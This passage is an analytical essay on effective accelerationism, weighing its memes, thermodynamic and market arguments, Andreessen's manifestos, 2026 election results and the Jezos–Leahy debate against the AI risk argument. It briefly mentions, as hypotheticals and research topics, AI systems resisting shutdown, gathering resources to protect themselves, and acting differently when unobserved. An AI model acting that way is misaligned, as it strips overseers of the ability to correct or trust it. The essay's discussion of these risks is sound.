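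But Munger's main concern was human dignity, and he wanted a ban on chatbots that call themselves "I". Gebru is not an ally of effective altruists either. In 2023 she and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL. Mathur (2026) explains in *P(doom)* that it groups effective altruism and rationalism with transhumanism and four other philosophies. The people who worry about extinction have thus been given the same kind of label themselves.

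The same test can be applied to the comments LessWrong readers left under Mowshowitz's essay on Jezos. One warned that personal attacks create so much mutual irritation that "the discussion bogs down entirely". Another passed on a friend's view that the quarrel was "transhumanist infighting", and that it was a smear to say Jezos would accept a murderous AI merely because he had no special attachment to biology. A third, more tribal reader suggested that influential people lapse into incoherence because they grew up without Yudkowsky's essays or his Harry Potter fan fiction.

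The countercharge therefore has some force against particular critics. But it can't justify the accelerationists' own insults, and it doesn't weaken the argument about AI risk, because the critics' rudeness has no bearing on whether AI is safe. Verdon described polarisation as part of his plan, whereas the LessWrong and Crooked Timber readers treated their own side's abuse as a failing.

### Whether spreading is evidence of truth

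These defences could all show that memes are a fair tactic without giving anyone a reason to believe the claims in the memes. They would give such a reason only if an idea's spread were some evidence that it is true. Two essays by Scott Alexander bear on this, although both predate e/acc and neither is about it.

In "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons" (2017), Alexander divided the means of winning a dispute into two kinds. Symmetric weapons, such as violence, work equally well for either side. Asymmetric weapons, such as reasoned debate, work better for the side that is right. Ravid (2021), in *Asymmetric Weapons*, quotes his qualification that this holds in ideal conditions, which "may or may not ever happen in real life". Alexander considered rhetoric symmetric too, because gifted persuaders have won followers for incompatible doctrines. He thought that people who win only with symmetric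 weapons are right by coincidence, if at all.

By this test, memes built for "memetic fitness" are symmetric. Verdon attributed their success to the awkwardness of arguing with a cartoon and to algorithms that reward polarisation, both of which would help a false message as much as a true one. As with the coffee argument, if an idea would have spread about as well whether it was true or false, its spread should hardly change anyone's mind. An accelerationist can fairly answer that a side which gives up symmetric weapons will lose to one that keeps them, but this is only a reason to make memes and doesn't give an onlooker any reason to trust them.

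Verdon could give a deeper reply, based on his belief that when cultures compete for followers, people gradually converge on the ones that help civilisation grow. Alexander came close to supporting a version of this view in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, a 2019 Slate Star Codex essay on whether debate might sometimes favour the wrong side.

His first examples are habits. As a boy he hated making phone calls, and his parents, who were reasonable people, argued him into making them. He lost the argument because he couldn't justify his aversion, and his life got worse as a result. A psychiatrist can get an autistic patient to admit that flapping their hands does them no good, and the patient will end up hating the psychiatrist. People often have good reasons for what they do that they can't put into words.

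The same can happen to a society. Alexander writes that around 1900, cleverer and better-informed British people were more likely to be socialists, and the best arguments against central planning would not appear for another quarter of a century. Many ordinary people resisted socialism anyway, for reasons such as king, country and God. Alexander thinks they were right, but he can't tell whether they were lucky or long cultural evolution had produced customs wiser than the people who followed them.

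An accelerationist could build on this by arguing that fear of AI is perhaps another mistake that only clever people make, and that the ordinary attachment to progress is sounder than its defenders can explain. This is a better argument than any about frog memes. But customs deserve that kind of trust because they have survived for generations, and e/acc was less than two years old in 2023. No society has yet lived with machines more capable than its people, so no custom can have adapted to them. It is also awkward for accelerationists to appeal to popular feeling, because much of it is hostile to AI.

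Alexander himself drew different lessons. He wrote that cultural evolution favours systems that are good at spreading, which is no evidence that they are ethical. He recommended trying new things on a small scale first. He also recommended "less intense competitive pressure in the marketplace of ideas", so that people have time to find arguments for an unpopular view, whereas memetic warfare increases that pressure.

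He also described what happens when people debate in very short messages. He favoured raising the pay of American legislators and cabinet secretaries to a million dollars a year, which would cost each person about two dollars and repay that many times over if decisions improved slightly. He expected that someone on Twitter would reply that he wanted to make millionaires richer while single mothers starved, and that he would lose. The format favours whichever side can make its point in a sentence. Both sides of the AI debate have short messages. Accelerationists can say "decel", and their opponents, whose full argument takes five steps, can say "AI will kill us all". The result of such a contest would therefore mean little, whoever won it.

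### The predictions of 2023 and what followed

Several observers expected the memes to backfire. In October 2023, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein wrote that treating so much of society with contempt would "turn people against the politics and policies of growth" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). That December, Mowshowitz warned that people who framed the debate as "e/acc vs. decel" would get a "rude awakening" once they left Silicon Valley and met public opinion. He also expected a different label to take over within a year. The writer Alexey Guzey thought e/acc would be gone by the end of 2024.

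Guzey was wrong about the name. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applied "decel", the movement's favourite insult, to the president whom much of the industry had supported, and blamed "effective accelerationists" for the outcome. In November 2025, the critic Benjamin Noys wrote in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* that people were claiming accelerationism as a position "less and less". He made an exception for e/acc, which he thought had given the idea new life in the upper levels of business.

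Mowshowitz did better, at least for politics. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the people who shape American AI policy into six groups and calls the investors who want light regulation the "Tech Right". A tracker of campaign money labels their side "pro-innovation". Neither name is a joke, and either would be easier to present to voters than "e/acc".

Under these plainer names, people with accelerationist aims gained influence. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were backing Leading the Future, a campaign group with 100 million dollars to spend on politicians friendly to AI. The group would follow the policy line of David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. By April 2026 the group and its affiliates had raised more than 140 million dollars, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape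 as cash piles up* (2026). Effective altruism also remained a target. Mathur describes a picture that an X account linked to the Department of War posted on 16 September 2026, in which Trump raises a fist over the Pentagon beside a promise that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". The picture resembles Verdon's memes, though he may not have influenced whoever made it.

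The midterm elections of November 2026 then went badly for the industry. By Gage's count, Tech Right groups spent 27.9 million dollars on campaigns up to 6 November, while groups that favour safety or a populist line on AI spent 44.4 million. (These figures cover independent spending on races, so they are not comparable with the sums Leading the Future raised.) Two of the populist groups campaigned against a total of eleven candidates, all of whom lost. Of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 40 went against the industry. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, and expected Democratic governors in Georgia and Texas to further restrict the building of data centres.

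These results are poor evidence about the effect of anybody's memes. The Democrats won by a landslide, so a group that happened to oppose candidates on the losing side would have a good record whatever it said about AI. Hashim thought that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' success partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggested that AI had touched on worries about the economy and about a government that serves the wealthy. Klein and Mowshowitz were therefore right that the public would be hostile, but the results don't show that accelerationists'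 manners caused the hostility. Most people who voted to restrict a data centre had probably never heard of e/acc.

At least one sympathiser changed his mind for reasons unrelated to manners. The economics writer Noah Smith endorsed Andreessen's manifesto in 2023 and argued that year that language models would not destroy humanity. In 2026, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he said he had become much more worried about a catastrophe. In 2023 he had assumed that such models could only talk, so they could do great harm only by persuading or teaching people. He had not foreseen that they would write and run software with little human help.

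His greatest fear was that a terrorist would strip the safeguards from a capable AI, use it to design a hundred lethal viruses, and have it break into automated laboratories to make them. He worried less that AI might disable the software that farm machinery depends on, because people could probably use a rival AI to repair it. In both cases he expected competition to push humans out of the work because keeping them involved is slower and costs more, which is an uncomfortable conclusion for a movement that trusts markets to direct technology.

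Smith accepted only part of the AI risk argument. He still expected a superintelligent AI to prefer peaceful coexistence, reasoning that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, and he thought an army of robots was some way off. He worried most about people misusing AI. He also admitted that his mood had influenced an earlier, gloomier post, because his rabbit had been ill.

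## Whether there are arguments behind the memes

One of the LessWrong readers who thought Mowshowitz had misread Jezos complained that he showed little curiosity about Jezos's views in the essay and spent a lot of time on what Yudkowsky supposed them to be. This reader recommended going to the source, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Jezos and bayeslord called "quickly put together". It lists points without deriving them, but it does contain a chain of reasoning.

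### The principles of 2022

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Life, evolution and intelligence all come from this tendency.
2. States and companies are larger organisms that compete for resources in the same way. Markets with plenty of variety adapt better than any central authority can plan.
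3. Competition favours higher intelligence, and conscious minds will beat unconscious "zombies".
4. People should therefore speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe", and should not hold AI back.

For the first premise the founders cited the physicist Jeremy England, who studies how matter driven by outside energy organises itself, and a theorem associated with Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. In a simple form, Crooks's result compares a process with its exact reverse:

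chance of the process ÷ chance of its reverse = e^(entropy produced ÷ k)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, a very small number, so the ratio is usually enormous. A burning log produces a lot of entropy, which is why smoke and ash never reassemble into a log. The founders made a far bigger claim when they inferred that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. The formula explains why a fire doesn't run backwards, but it doesn't compare the likelihood of a burnt forest with that of a standing one, or of a civilisation with that of bare rock.

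In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), a newsletter writer with a long attachment to similar philosophies agreed that people should align themselves with the will of the universe. But even this admirer suspected that explaining life and consciousness would take new physics. Even if the universe does favour whatever captures the most energy, that doesn't answer any of the five steps of the AI risk argument. It would give humans more reason to worry about sharing the universe with something better at capturing energy than they are.

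The second premise has better support. The founders appealed to a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which links the speed of natural selection to variety. In its simplest form, with each type's growth rate held fixed:

yearly rise in the average growth rate = variance of the growth rates

Suppose half the firms in a market, by size, grow at 2 per cent a year and half at 4 per cent. The faster half gradually makes up more of the market, so average growth rises from 3 per cent, at first by about 0.01 percentage points a year. If the rates are 0 and 6 per cent instead, the average rises nine times as fast. The founders concluded that rules that suppress variety slow improvement. They added that regulators see only part of what is happening, rely on crude models, and can be corrupted.

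These are serious objections to regulation, but they concern whether a government could slow AI without doing more harm than good, which is a separate question from whether AI is dangerous. Fisher's theorem is also only about success at growing. Firms that fail drop out of the average, and a market can survive losing them because others take their place. Humanity has no replacement, so trying everything and keeping what works is riskier when one failure could be final.

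The founders offered the third premise as an answer to "AGI alarmists", people who fear artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's). Its first half supports the alarmists' case. If competition favours whatever is best at finding resources, and machines become better at it than people, then people lose that competition. The founders remarked that humans would never have emerged if every ancestral species had feared being superseded, which may be true, but most of those species are now extinct.

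The claim about zombies would reassure someone who fears a future full of machines that feel nothing, but it gives no reason to think any humans would be there. The founders also offered no evidence for it. One LessWrong reader wanted evidence from both sides of that dispute and thought that experiments might settle it. Another argued that evolution produced consciousness because it was the shortest route to human abilities, but doubted that happiness gives much of an advantage, so the winners might be conscious and miserable.

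To answer the steps about goals, the founders needed a reason to expect that powerful AI would share human goals, or at least leave people unharmed. The outsider who read e/acc as "alignment by default" attributed this expectation to its faith that markets would avoid an outcome as costly as extinction. But markets mainly discourage losses that fall on whoever causes them. A company that releases a dangerous system keeps the profit, while the harm from a catastrophe would fall on everyone. Prices also reflect the wishes of those who have something to trade, and people might have very little once machines did all the work.

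Another response is to deny the orthogonality thesis. One of Mowshowitz's readers did so, and predicted that AIs of almost any design would care about other minds. Another reader replied with a thought experiment. Someone puts a superintelligent, benevolent AI in a simulation without its knowledge and keeps asking it what a hypothetical AI that wanted only paperclips would do in a given situation. They carry out each prediction outside the simulation, then wipe the benevolent AI's memory. The whole system now pursues paperclips with superhuman skill, even though the AI inside it is benevolent. If this works, it shows that a system can be intelligent without behaving well, and so that a dangerous system is possible, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce one.

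The final step of the founders' argument moves from what the universe does to what people should do. A reader of their post illustrated the gap between the two with a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, saying the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, the contributor who had raised the same objection in a Twitter Space added that the movement presents itself as brave but is defeatist when it tells people that fighting the universe is pointless.

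The founders hinted at a way to close the gap between physics and ethics when they addressed anyone who "seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". Someone who already wants that above all else doesn't need to derive the goal from physics. But then the argument rests on that value, and the thermodynamics only helps to predict what will serve it. Someone who also wants humans to survive can accept all the physics and still favour a slower pace.

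### Andreessen's two essays

Most people who put e/acc in their profiles probably got their views from something easier to read. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) stated his beliefs in about a hundred sentences that open with "We believe" or similar words. He listed "patron saints" instead of notes and citations, with Jezos and bayeslord at the top and John Galt, an Ayn Rand character, further down. Max Olson, who shared the manifesto and largely agreed with it, wondered whether this ideology and e/acc were moving towards "religion status".

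Andreessen's creed does contain arguments about growth. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, while the rest goes to everyone else. He also argues from prices and dispersed knowledge that central planning fails. On the danger from AI he mostly offers assurances, such as that people are the masters of technology and that "all the machines work for us". These assurances contradict the conclusion of the AI risk argument without disputing any of its premises.

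Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk" first among the names for what he considers a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation, along with "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but he also says the people who hold these ideas suffer from resentment, bitterness and rage. He treats fear of AI as a symptom, but doesn't explain what the people who fear it believe.

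404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* accused Andreessen of fighting a straw man, since most reasonable people like technology in general. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* complained that anyone could broadly agree with parts of the text, but that its point lay elsewhere. Philosophers call one version of this problem a motte and bailey, after a medieval castle whose occupants lived in the pleasant but exposed bailey and retreated to the fortified motte when attacked. Someone defends a modest claim ("progress is good") when challenged, then returns to a bold one ("nobody should slow AI").

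The manifesto's most notorious passage contains its best argument about AI. Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is a form of murder. Without the word "murder", this is a claim that delay causes deaths, which can be compared with the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, and that a policy delays it by a year. Counting only people alive today, we should expect the delay to save more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 60 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.75 percentage points. If AI would save one million people a year, the threshold falls to about 0.0125 percentage points. Counting future generations would lower it further.

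Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible, or that a delay would achieve nothing, could accept this calculation and still side with Andreessen. But Andreessen has to argue for one of these positions, and he doesn't do so in the manifesto.

He had tried to do so four months earlier in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay on the website of his firm, a16z. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argued that evolution made animals fight to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. In his view, it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

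This addresses the risk argument's steps about goals and self-preservation, but the argument doesn't depend on AI being alive. A chess program has no desires in the human sense, yet it defends its king because losing the king would stop it from winning. The worry is that a far more capable system would protect itself and gather resources for the same kind of reason. Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster also fits poorly with his expectation elsewhere in the essay that AI will become "the control layer for everything in the world".

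Andreessen also asked what would falsify the fear of AI and how anyone would know that danger was approaching. This is a fair demand, and those who fear AI can partly meet it. Researchers can test whether trained systems resist being switched off, or behave differently when given signs that they are unobserved. But extinction allows no repeated trials, so no experiment could directly confirm either the fear or his confidence.

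Andreessen wrote that it wasn't enough to impugn people's motives, but then said he would question them. He suggested that some of those who warn about AI want to dramatise the importance of their own work, others are paid to spread alarm, and the rest belong to an apocalyptic cult. He borrowed a theory of reform movements in which sincere "Baptists" campaign for a rule and cynical "Bootleggers" profit from it. By that reasoning, he was a Bootlegger for the other side, since he ended the essay by promising his firm's full backing to the engineers who build AI.

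Andreessen did accept one danger, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He thought existing laws already forbid those crimes, and that governments and companies should use AI for defence. He argued that a ban would fail because AI, unlike plutonium, is easy to come by, and enforcing one would require a world government that watched every computer. The Effective Altruism Forum contributor who compared AI with nuclear weapons saw the same ease of access as a reason to worry more. Both could be right if the ease with which AI spreads makes it both dangerous and hard to restrict. Andreessen thought the greatest risk was that China would come to dominate AI, and that the West should therefore move as fast as possible.

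So he had answers to the risk argument, though weak ones on the central point. His more famous text left them out.

### Whether AI is an exception

The effective altruist who answered e/acc in 2024 credited its supporters with a stronger argument than their slogans, which is that anyone who calls AI an exception to technology's good record needs hard evidence. In *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025), Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and thinks doom is likely, similarly says accelerationists treat a disaster from superintelligence as an "illegal exception" to the rule that faster technology is always the best bet. Both accounts come from opponents, but they match how Andreessen argues about earlier panics.

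Besides pointing to the history of unequal encounters, the effective altruist questioned what the good record of past progress shows. Most possible states of the world would kill us, the effective altruist argued, such as a planet that is much hotter or colder or gets far less sunlight. A few centuries of progress have avoided those states, but that doesn't prove that anything protects us from them. The more a technology can change the world at once, the more precisely people have to direct the change. If a change ends human life, no earlier or later benefit makes up for it. Abundant nuclear power, for example, would not make up for an all-out nuclear war.

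This argument is still abstract, which is what the accelerationist objected to. But it does show that a long run of good results is weak evidence about a step much larger than any in the record. It is less informative about whether AI will be such a step.

The same writer then tried to make a better case for acceleration than the accelerationists had. Sam Altman once tweeted that without AI people would just be waiting for an asteroid to hit. Critics mocked him, because asteroids large enough to wipe us out are so rare that humanity could spend tens of thousands of years building AI carefully. But dangers that humans create are much nearer. A benevolent superintelligence might protect people from all of them, so a delay leaves everyone exposed for longer. An accelerationist would need to name a danger that is comparable to AI, that is likely to strike before a slower programme could finish,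 and that AI would help to prevent.

The writer thought neither climate change nor nuclear war was likely enough to cause extinction in the next fifteen years, the time they then expected human-level AI to take. The best candidate was an engineered virus that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms and then kills nearly everyone. Even this didn't persuade the writer, since progress in AI may also make such viruses easier to design. But the argument depends on probabilities, and someone who estimated them differently could become an accelerationist without trusting the universe. They would have to admit that some technologies could kill everyone, which the writer thought most accelerationists were temperamentally unwilling to do.

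### The debates

The founders did engage with critics at length, although Jezos refused to debate Patel and Hendrycks. In 2023 he and bayeslord discussed AI safety for more than two hours on the podcast Moment of Zen with Nathan Labenz, who hosts a programme about AI, and two others. That September they and other accelerationists debated Shapira in a live audio session on X, and his recording of it runs nearly four hours.

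The Moment of Zen conversation came close to the central argument about AI risk. It covered whether people are now in the position of the Neanderthals before modern humans, whether society would botch AI as it had botched nuclear power, and the "unpriced opportunity cost" of doomerism, meaning the benefits people lose through excessive caution. Those losses are real, but a catastrophe has no market price either, so the complaint doesn't show whether the lost benefits outweigh the risk.

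Machine Learning Street Talk released the debate between Jezos and Connor Leahy on 3 February 2024. It opened with the question of whether governments should ban any technology, and the two men spent about eight minutes on leaded petrol. Leaded petrol is an awkward case for anyone who trusts markets to correct themselves, because companies sold it for decades after doctors warned about lead poisoning, and it took regulation to get it off the market.

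According to a listener on LessWrong, Jezos said that e/acc was about maximising free energy, not entropy, and Leahy asked whether it should then want to collapse the false vacuum. In physics, a false vacuum is empty space that is not in its lowest energy state, and ours may be one. If it collapsed, the change would spread at close to the speed of light, destroying everything it reached and releasing a huge amount of energy. The listener thought the question was in bad faith because Leahy was making Jezos state a goal and then taking its wording to an extreme. Another listener agreed that Leahy had debated very poorly but defended this question because Jezos so often claimed the support of physics.

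An absurd consequence refutes an ultimate goal but does little damage to a rule of thumb, so whether the question was fair depends on which of these free energy is to Jezos. Mowshowitz, who took detailed notes on the debate, recorded that Jezos admitted at least once that free energy and growth were not his only ultimate values. This concession is important because, once other values count, nobody can settle how fast to build AI by asking what captures the most energy, and the two men would have to discuss what else matters. They spent nearly ten minutes on the difference between "is" and "ought" and later returned to morality for almost fifteen.

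They also spent nearly ten minutes discussing openly publishing designs for the F-16 fighter jet, and then eight on attack and defence. A company faces the same problem when it decides whether to let anyone download a powerful AI model. Publication is safer if it helps defenders more than attackers, as Andreessen hoped it would. The effective altruist quoted above expected the reverse, because an attacker chooses the first move and can keep trying, while a defender has to succeed every time.

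Jezos and Leahy spent more than half an hour on institutions and regulation. Jezos stressed the dangers of excessive legislation and central control, while Leahy argued that society has to set limits on competition. Since a market also needs rules against theft and fraud, their disagreement was largely about which limits are worth having and who can be trusted to enforce them.

Mowshowitz was impressed by much of the debate. He thought that he, Jezos and Leahy had remarkably similar views of how the world works, but differed on a few points that changed the important decisions. He found Leahy's position consistent but relatively extreme, and credited Jezos with excellent questions, many of which had no good answer. Both debaters thought it had been a good discussion. Mowshowitz's praise is strong evidence that Jezos could argue, because he had written about Jezos with contempt two months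 before.

But Mowshowitz also heard Jezos alternate between reasonable claims and much bolder ones. Jezos would insist that accelerationists were asking only for something modest, when a few minutes' search would turn up larger demands. Mowshowitz gave the modest and bold personas separate names, and gave a third to the "lying, trolling" Jezos of Twitter, who did not appear in the debate. The debaters also accused each other of "bait and switch".

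The debate was long but spent little time on the steps of the risk argument. The segment labelled as being about AI lasted about five minutes, and one on existential risk, near the end, lasted about nine. This was partly because Leahy chose to focus on Jezos's values and trust in competition. Mowshowitz found this more useful than a discussion of Leahy's own views, but it meant that Jezos rarely had to explain why a superhuman AI would be safe.

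The good feeling did not last. Jezos accused Leahy of grandstanding and went back to posting memes, though he also invited Yudkowsky to debate him. The day after the release, he defended the memes in the Twitter Space that AlphaGrowth transcribed. He also claimed Leahy had called for violence. Mowshowitz checked the passage and found Leahy explaining that civilised competition depends on a state that can use force against people who break the rules. Mowshowitz thought Leahy's stark wording was a tactical mistake, but that Leahy had neither threatened anyone nor encouraged others to. Jezos had pointed out the mistake during the debate without seeming alarmed by it.
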